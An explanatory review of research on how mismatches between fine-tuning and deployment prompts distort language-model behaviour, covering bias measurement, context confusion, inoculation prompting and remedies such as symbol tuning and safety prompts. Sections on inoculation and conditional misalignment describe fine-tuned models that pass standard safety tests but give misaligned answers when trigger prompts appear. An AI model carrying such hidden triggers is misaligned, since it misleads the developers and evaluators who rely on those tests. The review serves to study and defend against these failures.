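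The researchers read 90 pairs of prompts chosen to illustrate the shifts and found that later prompts tended to be longer and to specify the format of the answer. Differences between regions included cultural references and language. One of the Paris prompts was in French, although the data was supposed to be in English, so some of the regional shift may be a change of language. Model copies lost fewer comparisons when the regions were more alike. Those trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77 per cent on prompts from California, compared with an average of 88 per cent across regions.

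Each of these models learned from 5,000 or 10,000 prompts, all from one period, group or place. The results apply most directly to a small model that a company tunes on its existing customers' requests and then offers to new customers. A general assistant's much broader post-training may already have included prompts from all of these groups.

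## How does the mismatch produce biased or unexpected outputs?

The mismatch can produce biased or unexpected outputs in two ways. The guidance in a prompt may be too weak to overcome the model's prior, so a stereotype learned in training still shapes its answers. Or fine-tuning may tie a behaviour to features of the training prompts, so the behaviour appears when a new prompt shares those features and disappears when it doesn't. The evidence that fine-tuning is responsible is much stronger in the second case, because researchers controlled the training data in most of those experiments.

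### Stereotypes that survive a request for fairness

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared the gender stereotypes a model shows when it continues a text with those it shows when it answers a question. The paper used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The pronoun could refer to either person in half of the sentences, as in "The mechanic greeted the receptionist because she was early", and to only one person in the rest.

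For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" and subtracted how often it chose it when the pronoun was "she". A positive score means the model associates the job with men. They did this once with the model simply continuing the text, which they call its intrinsic bias, and again with multiple-choice prompts that included the option "Unknown". Across four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94, with or without three examples in the prompt. (The published figures for Mistral without examples are identical to those for Llama 3 8B in every column, which is probably a copying error.)

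A high correlation means the same occupations lean the same way, but it doesn't measure the size of the bias. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the bias fell from 22.0 per cent in continued text to 9.9 per cent in multiple choice, even though the correlation was 0.94.

The researchers also asked the models to be fair. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the wording of that request. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with no examples in the prompt, including a later test in which the prompt stated the opposite of the stereotype.

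| Addition to the prompt | Average bias | Correlation with intrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| A request to promote gender equality | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| A request to embrace misogyny and gender bias | 32.8% | 0.97 |
| "All flutists are men, and all drummers are women" (with the occupations in question) | 18.1% | −0.62 |
| The same statement with "most" | 9.3% | −0.47 |

The request for equality lowered bias by only 2 points, although it was the most effective of several wordings. It reduced bias on the ambiguous sentences and slightly increased it on the others. The overall effect may have been small partly because a general request doesn't specify which answer the model should give for a particular sentence. The statements about flutists and drummers did specify an answer, and they reversed the pattern. Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" had almost no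 effect, so the reversal did not come just from adding a sentence.

The model now favoured the opposite stereotype, so reversing the pattern did not make it fair. The method was also unreliable across models. In Falcon 40B, the correlation stayed at 0.87 even when the prompt stated that all members of an occupation were of the less expected gender.

Demonstrations reduced the size of the bias more than they changed its pattern. With 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes and featured the most biased occupations more often, Llama 3 8B's average bias fell to 15.1 per cent, but the correlation was still 0.91.

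This fits the idea that the prior has more influence when guidance is weak, but it does not show that a mismatch with the fine-tuning data is the cause. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and their comparison with base models points to pretraining. The base versions of Mistral and Falcon had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between intrinsic and prompted bias, much like the tuned versions. Tuning also left the pattern of intrinsic bias almost unchanged, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between each base model and its tuned version.

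### Inferring a prior from outputs

The comparison above treats continued text as a direct view of the model's prior. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, instead estimate the prior from a model's answers to many prompts. They assume that, for each possible answer,

observed log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence from the prompt + noise,

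where the log-odds compare that answer with a fixed reference answer. The prior is the same for every prompt, while the evidence varies. If the researchers know the evidence, they can subtract it and estimate what remains.

The researchers tested the method using a shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places through the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns "a" into "d". They gave three small instruction-tuned models random strings of letters and asked which shift, from 0 to 25, had produced them. The strings contained no hidden message, so they should give no evidence for one shift over another. A model without a preference would give each shift a probability of about 4 per cent.

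None of the three models did. The two Gemma 3 models favoured a few small shifts, and the 4-billion-parameter version put much of its probability on one. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell suggest that this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and put more of it on large shifts.

When the evidence is zero, the Bayesian estimate is nearly the average of the observed log-odds, because it is their sum divided by slightly more than the number of prompts. The researchers' narrow uncertainty intervals show that they measured this average precisely, but not that the model would have the same preference if the question were worded differently. Asking about a shift cipher may itself make the model favor Caesar's version, in which case the estimate is a prior for that question and not a fixed preference of the model.

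The method is more useful for separating kinds of bias that a single score combines. The researchers applied it to BBQ, a benchmark whose questions about social groups sometimes lack the information needed to answer them. They sorted the answers into stereotyped, opposite and "unknown". The usual bias score for questions that lack this information amounts to the stereotyped share minus the opposite share. A model that answers 50, 40 and 10 per cent in those three categories therefore gets the same score as one that answers 12, 2 and 86 per cent, even though the first guesses nearly every time and the second usually answers "unknown".

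The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed both patterns. Its bias scores for disability and religion were similar, but it rarely chose "unknown" on disability questions and mostly chose it on religion questions. Correcting the model would therefore mean getting it to choose "unknown" more often on disability and to balance the few guesses it makes on religion.

These experiments don't test prompt shift, because they had no base models and no guidance that might have changed the answers. They show how to measure a prior, which would be necessary for testing whether the prior explains a later failure. The method would then also need a reliable value for the evidence in each prompt, and so far the researchers have only used prompts where they could treat the evidence as constant.

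### Small changes that reverse a bias score

A few words in a prompt can reverse a measured bias, which is surprising if priors are so persistent. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six instruction-tuned models descriptions such as "There is a person with long hair" and measured which pronoun the models were most likely to use for that person. They varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender.

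Most models averaged a change of about 0.5 on a scale from 0, where the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" stay the same, to 1, where the old and new probabilities do not overlap. Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction, although it hardly affected Llama 3.1. When the prompt looked more like a test of gender bias, the models used "they" more and "he" less.

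Gao and Kreiss then made small changes to existing bias tests. One test asks questions such as whether women or men prefer a certain subject. Gao and Kreiss added the words "Gender Bias Test:" to the start of each prompt. In one version of the test, the bias score of Flan-T5-large changed from 0.42 to −0.10, so the measured bias reversed direction. The other three sizes of Flan-T5 became less biased by this measure but kept the same direction. The largest model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.19. The answers also became less varied, so the scores may have fallen partly because the models gave the same answer to more questions.

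Some of the pronoun changes may also come from the difference between asking "What word comes to mind?" and "What gendered pronoun comes to mind?" In the published multiple-choice templates, one version offers "She" and the other offers "They". If the researchers used those options as printed, that difference alone would increase the use of "they".

The results may be consistent with those of Sivakumar and colleagues, because the average bias can change direction while the pattern across occupations stays the same. Suppose four occupations have bias scores of +50, +30, +10 and −10, for an average of +20. If a new prompt lowers every score by 30, the average becomes −10, but the old and new scores still have a correlation of exactly 1. The two studies also measured different choices, one between occupations and the other mostly between pronouns, where the neutral "they" gives the model a way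 to avoid stereotypes. Determining whether the studies disagree would require calculating both measures on the same answers.

Gao and Kreiss varied the prompt and kept the model the same, so they show that changing the prompt changes the measured bias, but they do not show why. They suggest that instruction tuning may teach models to recognise the format of an evaluation, and that preference training may reward socially desirable answers to it. If so, the models learned fairer answers for prompts that look like fairness tests and kept their old defaults elsewhere. The study did not test this explanation because it had no base models for comparison.

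### Appropriate training data, inappropriate answers

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning can carry a behaviour into the wrong setting. They fine-tuned models on advice appropriate to its context, then asked them about situations where the same advice would be harmful. They call the resulting failure context confusion.

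They built three pairs of settings:

- Choosing animals by sex for breeding is normal in farming. The test questions were about gender equality among people, such as fairness at work.
- Keeping and sharing research data helps other scientists check the results. The test questions were about private data, such as an app's records of its users.
- A documentary may accurately describe animals jumping from high cliffs. The test questions were about people's physical safety.

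For each pair, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. The researchers removed the training examples that an automatic judge rated as misaligned, usually less than 1 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Luna then rated the answers to the test questions from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers counted answers scoring 70 or more as misaligned. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning on the matching data.

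| Test questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.6 → 29.2 | 3.0 → 43.6 | 3.4 → 51.1 |
| Privacy | 1.0 → 11.9 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 2.2 → 28.2 |
| Physical safety | 6.9 → 18.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 | 25.8 → 31.4 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

The small rise in the Llama models' misaligned answers about safety probably understates the effect of the safety data, because it is measured against the original model. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the gender or privacy data instead, its rate of misaligned answers to the safety questions fell from 20.9 per cent to 11.7 or 10.4 per cent. The safety data raised the rate by about 16 points compared with those copies, rather than the 6 points measured against the original model.

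Most of the harm occurred within the matching subject. On a standard test for broad misalignment, no fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers more than 2 per cent of the time. A developer who ran only general safety tests could therefore miss a model that gave harmful advice about privacy nearly a third of the time.

The percentages do not estimate how often users would see such answers, because the researchers asked for test questions that paired closely with the training examples, then had another model make them more challenging. Rewording the questions to be less similar to the training examples reduced the effect but did not remove it. A similar effect appeared with real training data. In Dolly, a public instruction-tuning dataset, the researchers found 391 examples that ask the model to choose among options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models fine-tuned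 on these were more likely than models fine-tuned on 391 random Dolly examples to give unfair answers about groups of people, for instance when asked which job applicants to avoid.

### Why the behaviour transfers

Bakman and colleagues think the behaviour transfers because the model represents the training and test questions in similar ways. In a simplified case, a layer multiplies an input h by a weight matrix W. If training changes W by ΔW, the output for h changes by hΔW, so two similar inputs get similar changes even if only one of them appeared in training.

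The researchers compared the models' internal states at the last word of each question. Before fine-tuning, the states for a training question and a test question were almost as similar as the states for two training questions. Fine-tuning also changed the states for training and test questions in similar directions.

They tested whether such changes can cause the harmful answers by adding the average change in the training questions to the original model's internal states as it read the test questions. This produced more misaligned answers than adding a random change. They then fine-tuned the models again while subtracting the typical internal state of a test question from those of the training questions. In most settings, misalignment fell substantially. The models also learned the training data somewhat less well, with loss falling from 3.99 to 1.32 instead of 0.94. Weaker learning may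 therefore explain part of the improvement.

The kind of extra training data that helped also fits this explanation. For the privacy task, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 appropriate answers to privacy questions returned the rate to about its level before fine-tuning. After training, including good examples in the prompt also helped.

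This study comes much closer to showing that a mismatch between training and use is the cause, because the researchers chose the fine-tuning data, tested the same models before and after, and changed the proposed mechanism directly. The form of the question was familiar, but the behaviour requested did not match the training. The models gave too much weight to the form and too little to the words that made the situation different, such as those saying that the data belonged to an app's users.

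### Training with an instruction that will later be absent

Developers can also deliberately use the link between a behaviour and its training prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied training data that teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait together. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then removed it when they tested the model. In one example, all the training responses were in Spanish and capital letters. Training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" taught the model to use capitals while still answering in English.

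This is probably because the instruction already makes the model speak Spanish, so the model can fit the training data with little change to its general tendency to do so. The prompt contains no instruction to use capitals, so the model has to learn that from training. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly an instruction drew out the unwanted behaviour before training, the less of it generally remained afterwards. This agrees with Shi, Chen and colleagues, who found that training does less damage to performance on other tasks when the prompt already makes the correct answers probable.

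But adding an instruction during training and removing it later also makes the training prompts different from the test prompts, and that difference alone might weaken any trait. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this by replacing the instruction with text unrelated to the unwanted trait, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". If the trait still weakens, the change of prompt is a likely cause.

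In several of the seven experiments, irrelevant text weakened at least some traits. Real inoculation instructions also often weakened traits the researchers wanted to keep. In one case, they trained a model on responses that were both French and playful, with a fixed instruction to be playful. Without that instruction, the model became less playful and also less likely to answer in French. When they trained with thousands of different wordings of the instruction, so that the model could no longer tie its behaviour to one exact sentence, most of the French returned and playfulness increased only slightly.

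In most of the other experiments, varying the wording also brought back the unwanted trait. With the Spanish and capitals data, irrelevant text did not weaken the traits in the main test, and it made them carry over better to new questions. Riché and Warncke conclude that the changed prompt explains part of the effect in at least some cases, but they cannot say how much, and they ran most configurations only once. Still, they changed the training prompt while keeping the responses the same, so their experiments show that a mismatch between training and test prompts can make a behaviour disappear.

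There is also good evidence that the mismatch is only part of the explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful response makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Strong inoculation reduced it from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. Instructions that asked for the bad behaviour reduced it more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained when the instruction was still present during testing, so a change of prompt cannot explain all of the protection.

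### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation can hide an unwanted trait without removing it. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved normally without that instruction, but "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. That result alone proves little, since the prompt asks for bad behaviour. "You write secure code" also brought back some of the misalignment, apparently because it mentions writing code. This result is more revealing because the prompt asks for the opposite of what the training data contained.

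*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The model seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave misaligned answers, even about gender roles, when the system prompt mentioned teaching a course on secure coding. GPT-4o gave only 0.3 per cent misaligned answers under the educational prompt, so this kind of training does not always create a hidden trigger.

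In both cases, the prompt alone could be causing some of the effect, independently of the fine-tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) addresses this for a related method, which trains a model to associate bad behaviour with a newly invented token. Prompts containing cues from training increased misalignment only in models that had been fine-tuned this way. Prompts that negated the training instruction often triggered the behaviour too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

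*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour when they produced internal states similar to those produced by the training instruction. Similar wording does not reliably predict which prompts will act as triggers. The link with internal states resembles the explanation for context confusion, but the evidence is only a correlation. Bakman and colleagues, however, changed the similarity during training and found that the harmful answers became less common.

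## What makes guidance in the prompt take effect again?

On current evidence, a user who cannot retrain the model does best by adding demonstrations from the exact setting the model gets wrong. General instructions have helped less. Developers have stronger options, and in one experiment brief extra training raised steerability from near zero to over 90 per cent. But each method restores the effect of a particular kind of guidance, and researchers have tried most of them only on small models.

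### What a user can do without retraining

Bakman and colleagues tried to use prompts to correct models that had learned in fine-tuning to carry advice from one setting into another. They first gave a general instruction that appropriate behaviour depends on context and that the model should distinguish carefully between settings. This lowered the share of misaligned answers on privacy questions by at most 6 percentage points. On questions about gender and physical safety, it sometimes raised that share, especially in the Llama models.

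Demonstrations worked much better than the general instruction. The researchers added between 2 and 32 good answers to other questions from the affected setting, with a new selection for each test question. This removed nearly all the misalignment caused by fine-tuning, except in Llama-3-8B on gender equality. The general instruction probably did less because it relied on the model to distinguish an app's user records from research data, which the model was failing to do. But writing the demonstrations requires knowing which setting is affected, and general safety tests did not reveal it.

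A user who can see the model's probabilities can also correct its answers afterwards. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, noticed that the subject matter of demonstrations can bias a model even when the labels are balanced. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, sort news articles into four categories. When the demonstrations leaned towards business stories, the model gave "business" an average probability of 34 per cent, although it was the correct label for 25 per cent of the test articles. When they leaned towards sport, the model gave "sports" an average of 30 per cent.

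Their method, in-context calibration, estimates this bias from the demonstrations. It removes one demonstration from the prompt and has the model classify that text using the others. It then repeats the classification with the words of the text shuffled. Averaging the results over all the demonstrations gives b(y), the model's general inclination towards label y. The corrected answer is the label with the highest value of

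p(y | query, demonstrations) / b(y).

Suppose the model gives an article a probability of 36 per cent for "business" and 28 per cent for "technology", while b is 40 per cent for "business" and 20 per cent for "technology". Dividing the model's probabilities by b gives 0.9 for "business" and 1.4 for "technology", so the answer changes from "business" to "technology".

Across 27 classification datasets, the correction raised GPT-J's average F1 score from 0.48 to 0.60 with ordinary labels, and from 0.40 to 0.49 when numbers unrelated to the task replaced the labels. With eight demonstrations, the correction needs 16 extra classifications, whose results the user can reuse for every query with the same demonstrations. It works only for a fixed list of labels. Jang and colleagues did not compare tuned models with their base models, so the benefit for a tuned model is uncertain.

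Calibration cannot make a model follow reversed labels. Since b(y) is the same for every query, dividing by it changes the odds between two labels by the same factor each time. A model that gives "positive" higher odds for a warm review than for a hostile one will still do so after the correction. Calibration can remove an overall lean towards one label, but it cannot supply a rule that the model has not learned from the demonstrations.

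### Training with labels the model cannot guess

Ordinary instruction tuning lets a model ignore demonstrations, because the instruction and the usual meanings of the labels already define the task. Symbol tuning removes both. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, researchers from Google and Stanford trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets, with the instructions deleted and the labels replaced by arbitrary words, numbers or character strings from a pool of about 30,000. Each prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per class, and the model could predict the last label only by working out the rule from the demonstrations.

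They then tested the models on 11 other datasets, with four demonstrations per class. Random guessing would score 42.4 per cent on average.

| Test prompt | 8B model, before | 8B model, after | 540B model, before | 540B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels and an instruction | 63.9% | 57.6% | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Ordinary labels only | 61.6% | 54.3% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Arbitrary labels and an instruction | 42.4% | 58.2% | 70.7% | 80.0% |
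| Arbitrary labels only | 44.2% | 52.8% | 58.1% | 63.6% |

The largest model improved with every kind of prompt. The smallest improved with arbitrary labels but lost 6 to 7 points with ordinary ones, perhaps because the training overwrote some of what it had learned about the meanings of those labels. The training would therefore be a poor choice for a company that mostly uses a small model on conventional tasks.

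The researchers also tested reversed labels, which the training had not included. Symbol tuning raised accuracy, scored against the reversed labels, by an average of 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 34.0 points for the largest. This brought the models level with the original PaLM or slightly above it, undoing the loss from instruction tuning. But average accuracy was still not significantly better than guessing. The models clearly followed reversed labels on a few datasets, including the one on subjective and objective sentences, where even small untuned models had followed them.

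The amount of computing was modest by the standards of model training. The 8-billion-parameter model took about an hour on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and the largest took six hours on 512.

### Training on many answers from one source

While a symbol-tuned model learns to find the one right label, Sorensen and colleagues designed Spectrum Tuning for tasks with many reasonable answers, such as predicting how a particular person would respond to a survey. Each training sequence contains a description of the task, followed by several outputs from the same person or process in random order. The training loss covers only the outputs, so the model does not learn to predict the descriptions or questions.

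When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit. For each later output, it can lower its loss by using the earlier ones to narrow the range. In a fifth of the sequences, the researchers leave out the description and exclude the first output from the loss, since the model would have nothing to base that prediction on. They train for a single pass through the data, which helps keep the probabilities well calibrated.

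The researchers compared the Spectrum-tuned models with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama on five multiple-choice tasks from new data sources. Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than instruction tuning in all 15 combinations of model and task and higher accuracy in 10, but the average gain in accuracy was less than a point. Its loss was lower than the base models' in 14 cases and tied in one, while its accuracy was significantly better in three cases, worse in two and about the same in the rest.

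So the method mainly improves the model's probabilities and changes its top answer much less. On the World Values Survey, for example, Gemma's loss after Spectrum Tuning was 1.36, slightly lower than the base model's and about a third of the instruction-tuned version's, while accuracy differed by less than 3 points. The method also clearly failed on some tasks. Llama's accuracy at predicting which of three flights a simulated traveller would choose fell from 42.0 per cent in the base model to 33.4 per cent after Spectrum Tuning, about the same as guessing.

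Spectrum Tuning starts from the base model and uses no chat data. It replaces the system, user and assistant roles in the chat template with "description", "input" and "output". The resulting model is therefore an alternative to an ordinary assistant for jobs such as simulating survey respondents. These results do not show that an assistant could gain this kind of steerability while keeping its usual skills.

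### Training models to use supplied text

Wang and colleagues had traced missed sentences in long prompts partly to the chat template. They suggested marking the training examples that require close use of the user's text. Their method runs a small tuned model over the instruction data and measures how much attention each word of a response gives to the user's messages. If the average exceeds 0.6, they add a special token to the end of the instruction. After the developer fine-tunes the model as usual, a user who wants it to rely on a supplied document adds the same token.

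The tests used three base models of up to 8 billion parameters and three instruction datasets. Recall of the planted sentence rose most for Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, from 34 to 70 per cent. When recall was already near 100 per cent, there was little room for improvement, and in one case it fell by about a point. Scores on the SQuAD reading comprehension test rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but by less than 3 points each time.

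The token made general answers worse in some models. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 10, scores fell in three of the nine combinations, including a drop from 6.5 to 5.7 for Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT. Wang and colleagues note that the token may also pick up the style of the examples it marks, especially when there are few of them, as in ShareGPT. They added the token to every test prompt, so leaving it out for ordinary questions might avoid the decline.

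Passages that contradict the model's memory are a harder test. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses them to compare prompts, changes to decoding and further training. The figures below are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, several changed facts | Llama-3.1-8B, conflict in reasoning | Qwen3-8B, several changed facts | Qwen3-8B, conflict in reasoning |
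|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage with no special method | 22.5% | 53.1% | 50.2% | 23.8% |
| Opinion prompt | 57.3% | 15.1% | 61.1% | 13.9% |
| CAD (adjusted decoding) | 11.4% | 42.7% | 48.3% | 28.7% |
| Context-DPO (preference training) | 67.7% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 24.0% |
| ProbeRAG (attention training) | 87.7% | 64.4% | 89.7% | 61.6% |

The opinion prompt, which presents the passage as somebody's view, had the same mixed effect on Qwen as on Llama. CAD, which adjusts the model's word probabilities as it writes, made Llama worse on both tests. Context-DPO greatly improved Llama on changed facts but had almost no effect on Qwen, which is the same size.

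ProbeRAG is the paper's own method. It has GPT-4o split the passage into single statements and keeps those closest to the question. A small classifier then reads the model's internal states and marks the statements that conflict with its memory. The classifier's training data are counterfactual, consisting of facts before and after someone edited them. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model with the loss

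(1 − λ) × (ordinary prediction loss) + λ × (average of 1 − attention to the marked statements).

A larger λ pushes the model harder to attend to statements it would otherwise overlook. ProbeRAG also did better than the unmodified models on SQuAD, where the passages are accurate. But it combines three changes and requires a second, stronger model to prepare each passage, so the improvement can't all be attributed to attention training.

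### Restoring the opposing view

Dierking and colleagues tried to repair the Llama-3.1 models they had trained to favour one side of a cultural value. They turned the original training questions into recognition questions, which ask only what action fits a described view, and fine-tuned the models on the correct answers for both sides. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions. With a neutral prompt, the models still mostly chose the side they had originally learned to favour.

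The extra training included no instructions to adopt a view, so it was not simply practice for the steering test. But the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may be transfer between two closely related tasks. One simple explanation is that either action could be correct in the recognition data, depending on the description, so training on it broke the habit of always choosing the same side. The team tried this training on only one of its three models.

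They also propose a way to keep the default itself from becoming one-sided. The developer specifies a target, such as an even split between two views, and adds a penalty to the usual reward objective:

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(model ‖ base model) − (1/η) × KL(views expressed ‖ target).

A smaller η gives a stronger penalty for missing the target. In the best solution, the share of answers expressing a view is proportional to

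(share under ordinary reward training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α, where α = β / (β + η).

Suppose ordinary reward training would lead a model to express one view 99 per cent of the time, and the target is 50 per cent. With α = 0.5, the share falls to 91 per cent, and with α = 0.9 it falls to 61 per cent. The penalty changes how often the model expresses each view, but the responses within a view keep the same relative probabilities they would have under ordinary reward training.

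Without the added penalty, the odds of the better-rewarded view grow without limit as β increases. With the penalty, they approach the target odds multiplied by exp(η × reward gap), where the reward gap is the difference in reward between the best responses for each view. If the target odds are even and η times the gap is 1, the odds level off at 2.7 to 1. The less rewarded view can become rare, but increasing β alone cannot eliminate it.

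During training, stance-distribution matching uses one language model to find prompts where the views matter and another to rate the stance of several sampled responses. It pools the ratings from all these prompts before comparing them with the target, because estimating a separate distribution for each prompt would take many more samples. In two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method raised the reward on one cultural dimension and moved the mix of views on another closer to its target. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method also preserves steerability. A model that expresses each of two views half the time may still be poor at giving a particular one on request.

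### Choosing the training prompt, or bypassing the prompt

Shi and colleagues found that training with different paraphrases of an instruction harmed performance on other tasks by very different amounts, so they developed a method for choosing the paraphrase. Before each round of fine-tuning, they generate several paraphrases and use a sample of the training data to measure how well the current model predicts the correct answers under each one. They then train with the paraphrase that gives the lowest loss.

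Of the ten signals they compared, including the prompt's length, its readability and the model's initial scores, this loss best predicted performance on other tasks. Calculating it takes little compute compared with fine-tuning, and a developer can combine the method with others. Shi and colleagues report that the method reduces forgetting and improves performance on unseen tasks. It preserves a model's response to prompts outside the latest training data, but these results don't show whether guidance can override a strong prior.

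*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger change by giving the model a separate input for guidance. According to Xie and colleagues, an ordinary model has to infer the kind of document from the text, so guidance competes with everything else in the prompt. A separate input can directly specify features of the coming text, such as its topic or style.

To build such a model, the researchers divided the pretraining documents into short segments and labelled each with features from the internal activity of a Gemma 3 model. They grouped these features into 844 units, each with a description in words. The new model, Mancelle-3B, has one part that reads the units for the coming segment and another that uses them to predict the words. Information flows only from the units to the text, so nothing in the text can change the guidance. The researchers also spliced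 together pieces of different documents, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting the next words and the units more useful.

When no one supplies the units, the model predicts them. A user can then steer the model by mixing in the units for a chosen concept, and another component can select those units from a one-sentence description.

Castillo and colleagues tested 100 concepts, using a language model to judge how strongly each appeared in the answers. Mancelle-3B expressed the concepts more strongly than the similarly sized Pythia-2.8B did under four existing steering methods. But Pythia did better still when they fine-tuned it to follow a concept named in its prompt. On two stronger small models, ordinary prompting was about as effective, and the answers were better overall. The separate input had a clearer advantage when other text in the prompt worked against the guidance.

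The method takes a lot of computing because it requires pretraining a new model. Labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computing as the pretraining. Castillo and colleagues instead repeated a smaller dataset nearly ten times, and they attribute the model's somewhat lower benchmark scores to this repetition. On MMLU, Mancelle-3B scored 35 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the tuned Pythia model and 57 per cent for a Qwen model of about the same size.

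### When a mismatch is useful

Most of these remedies try to reduce the effect of a mismatch between training and use, but a developer can also create such a mismatch on purpose to protect a behaviour that fine-tuning would otherwise weaken. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, 2024) studied chat models that became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school mathematics, with and without a safety prompt that told the model to be helpful, respectful and safe, and then tested each version with and without the same prompt.

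The last column below shows how often, across 400 harmful requests, the model's answer received GPT-4's highest harm rating. Results for fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs.

| Prompt in fine-tuning | Prompt in use | Mathematics problems solved | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 11.0% |
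| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Using the safety prompt both during and after fine-tuning gave the worst safety result in the table. Fine-tuning without it and adding it afterwards kept harmful answers close to the original level, but the mathematics score was about 3 points lower. Lyu and colleagues found similar benefits with Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with medical and general instruction data.

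A likely reason is that every mathematics example showed the model complying with a request, so including the safety prompt with those examples taught the model to comply when that prompt was present. Leaving the prompt out of fine-tuning preserved more of its earlier association with caution. A fine-tuned classifier fails when its template changes because of the same link between behaviour and template, but here the link benefits the developer.

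Accuracy can fall further with other templates. When the researchers fine-tuned with a template from the Alpaca dataset and then switched to the safety prompt, harmful answers fell from 46 to 1 per cent, but accuracy in mathematics also fell, from 33 to 22 per cent. Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data reduced harmful answers almost to zero on requests similar to those examples. The reduction was much smaller on a set of unfamiliar requests, where the deliberate mismatch still helped.

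### Firm defaults and openness to guidance

The methods differ greatly in the kind of guidance they restore, and the most broadly tested ones are not always the most effective.

| Method | What it improves | Main cost or limit | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from the affected setting | Appropriate behaviour in that setting | Someone must identify the setting first | Four models, up to 8B |
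| In-context calibration | Balance between labels | Fixed list of labels and access to probabilities | 27 datasets, up to 20B |
| Symbol tuning | Learning a labelling rule from demonstrations | Small model worse with ordinary labels | 11 datasets, up to 540B |
| Spectrum Tuning | Probabilities for varied answers | No chat training | Three model families, up to 14B |
| Context indicators | Use of supplied text | Sometimes worse general answers | Three models, up to 8B |
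| Recognition tuning | Taking the opposing view | Similar wording in training and test | One model |
| Stance-distribution matching | Mix of views in the default | Repeated sampling and judging | Two preliminary runs, 8B |
| Conditional pretraining | Control over concepts and style | A new pretraining run | 3B |

Recognition tuning had one of the largest effects with the least training, but the evidence comes from one model and one kind of multiple-choice question. Only symbol tuning was tested on models with more than 20 billion parameters, and those models belong to a family from 2022. In the published results described here, no method in the table was tested on a current frontier assistant.

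A model can in principle have a firm default and still respond to guidance in the prompt. Recognition tuning made models steerable without removing their default, and GPT-4.1 mini stayed mostly steerable after light preference training had made its default almost completely one-sided. A developer can therefore choose what a model does when the prompt gives no direction, and can separately choose how easily a prompt changes that behavior.

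It is harder to decide whose guidance should be able to change what the model does. Each CDEval question has two reasonable answers, so the model succeeds if it follows an instruction to favor either one. When a user makes a harmful request, however, the developer wants the model not to follow the user's instruction. Higher steerability on CDEval does not show whether a model has also become easier to talk out of a refusal. The safety prompt in Lyu and colleagues' experiment is also guidance, and the developer uses it to make the model less responsive to some of its users.

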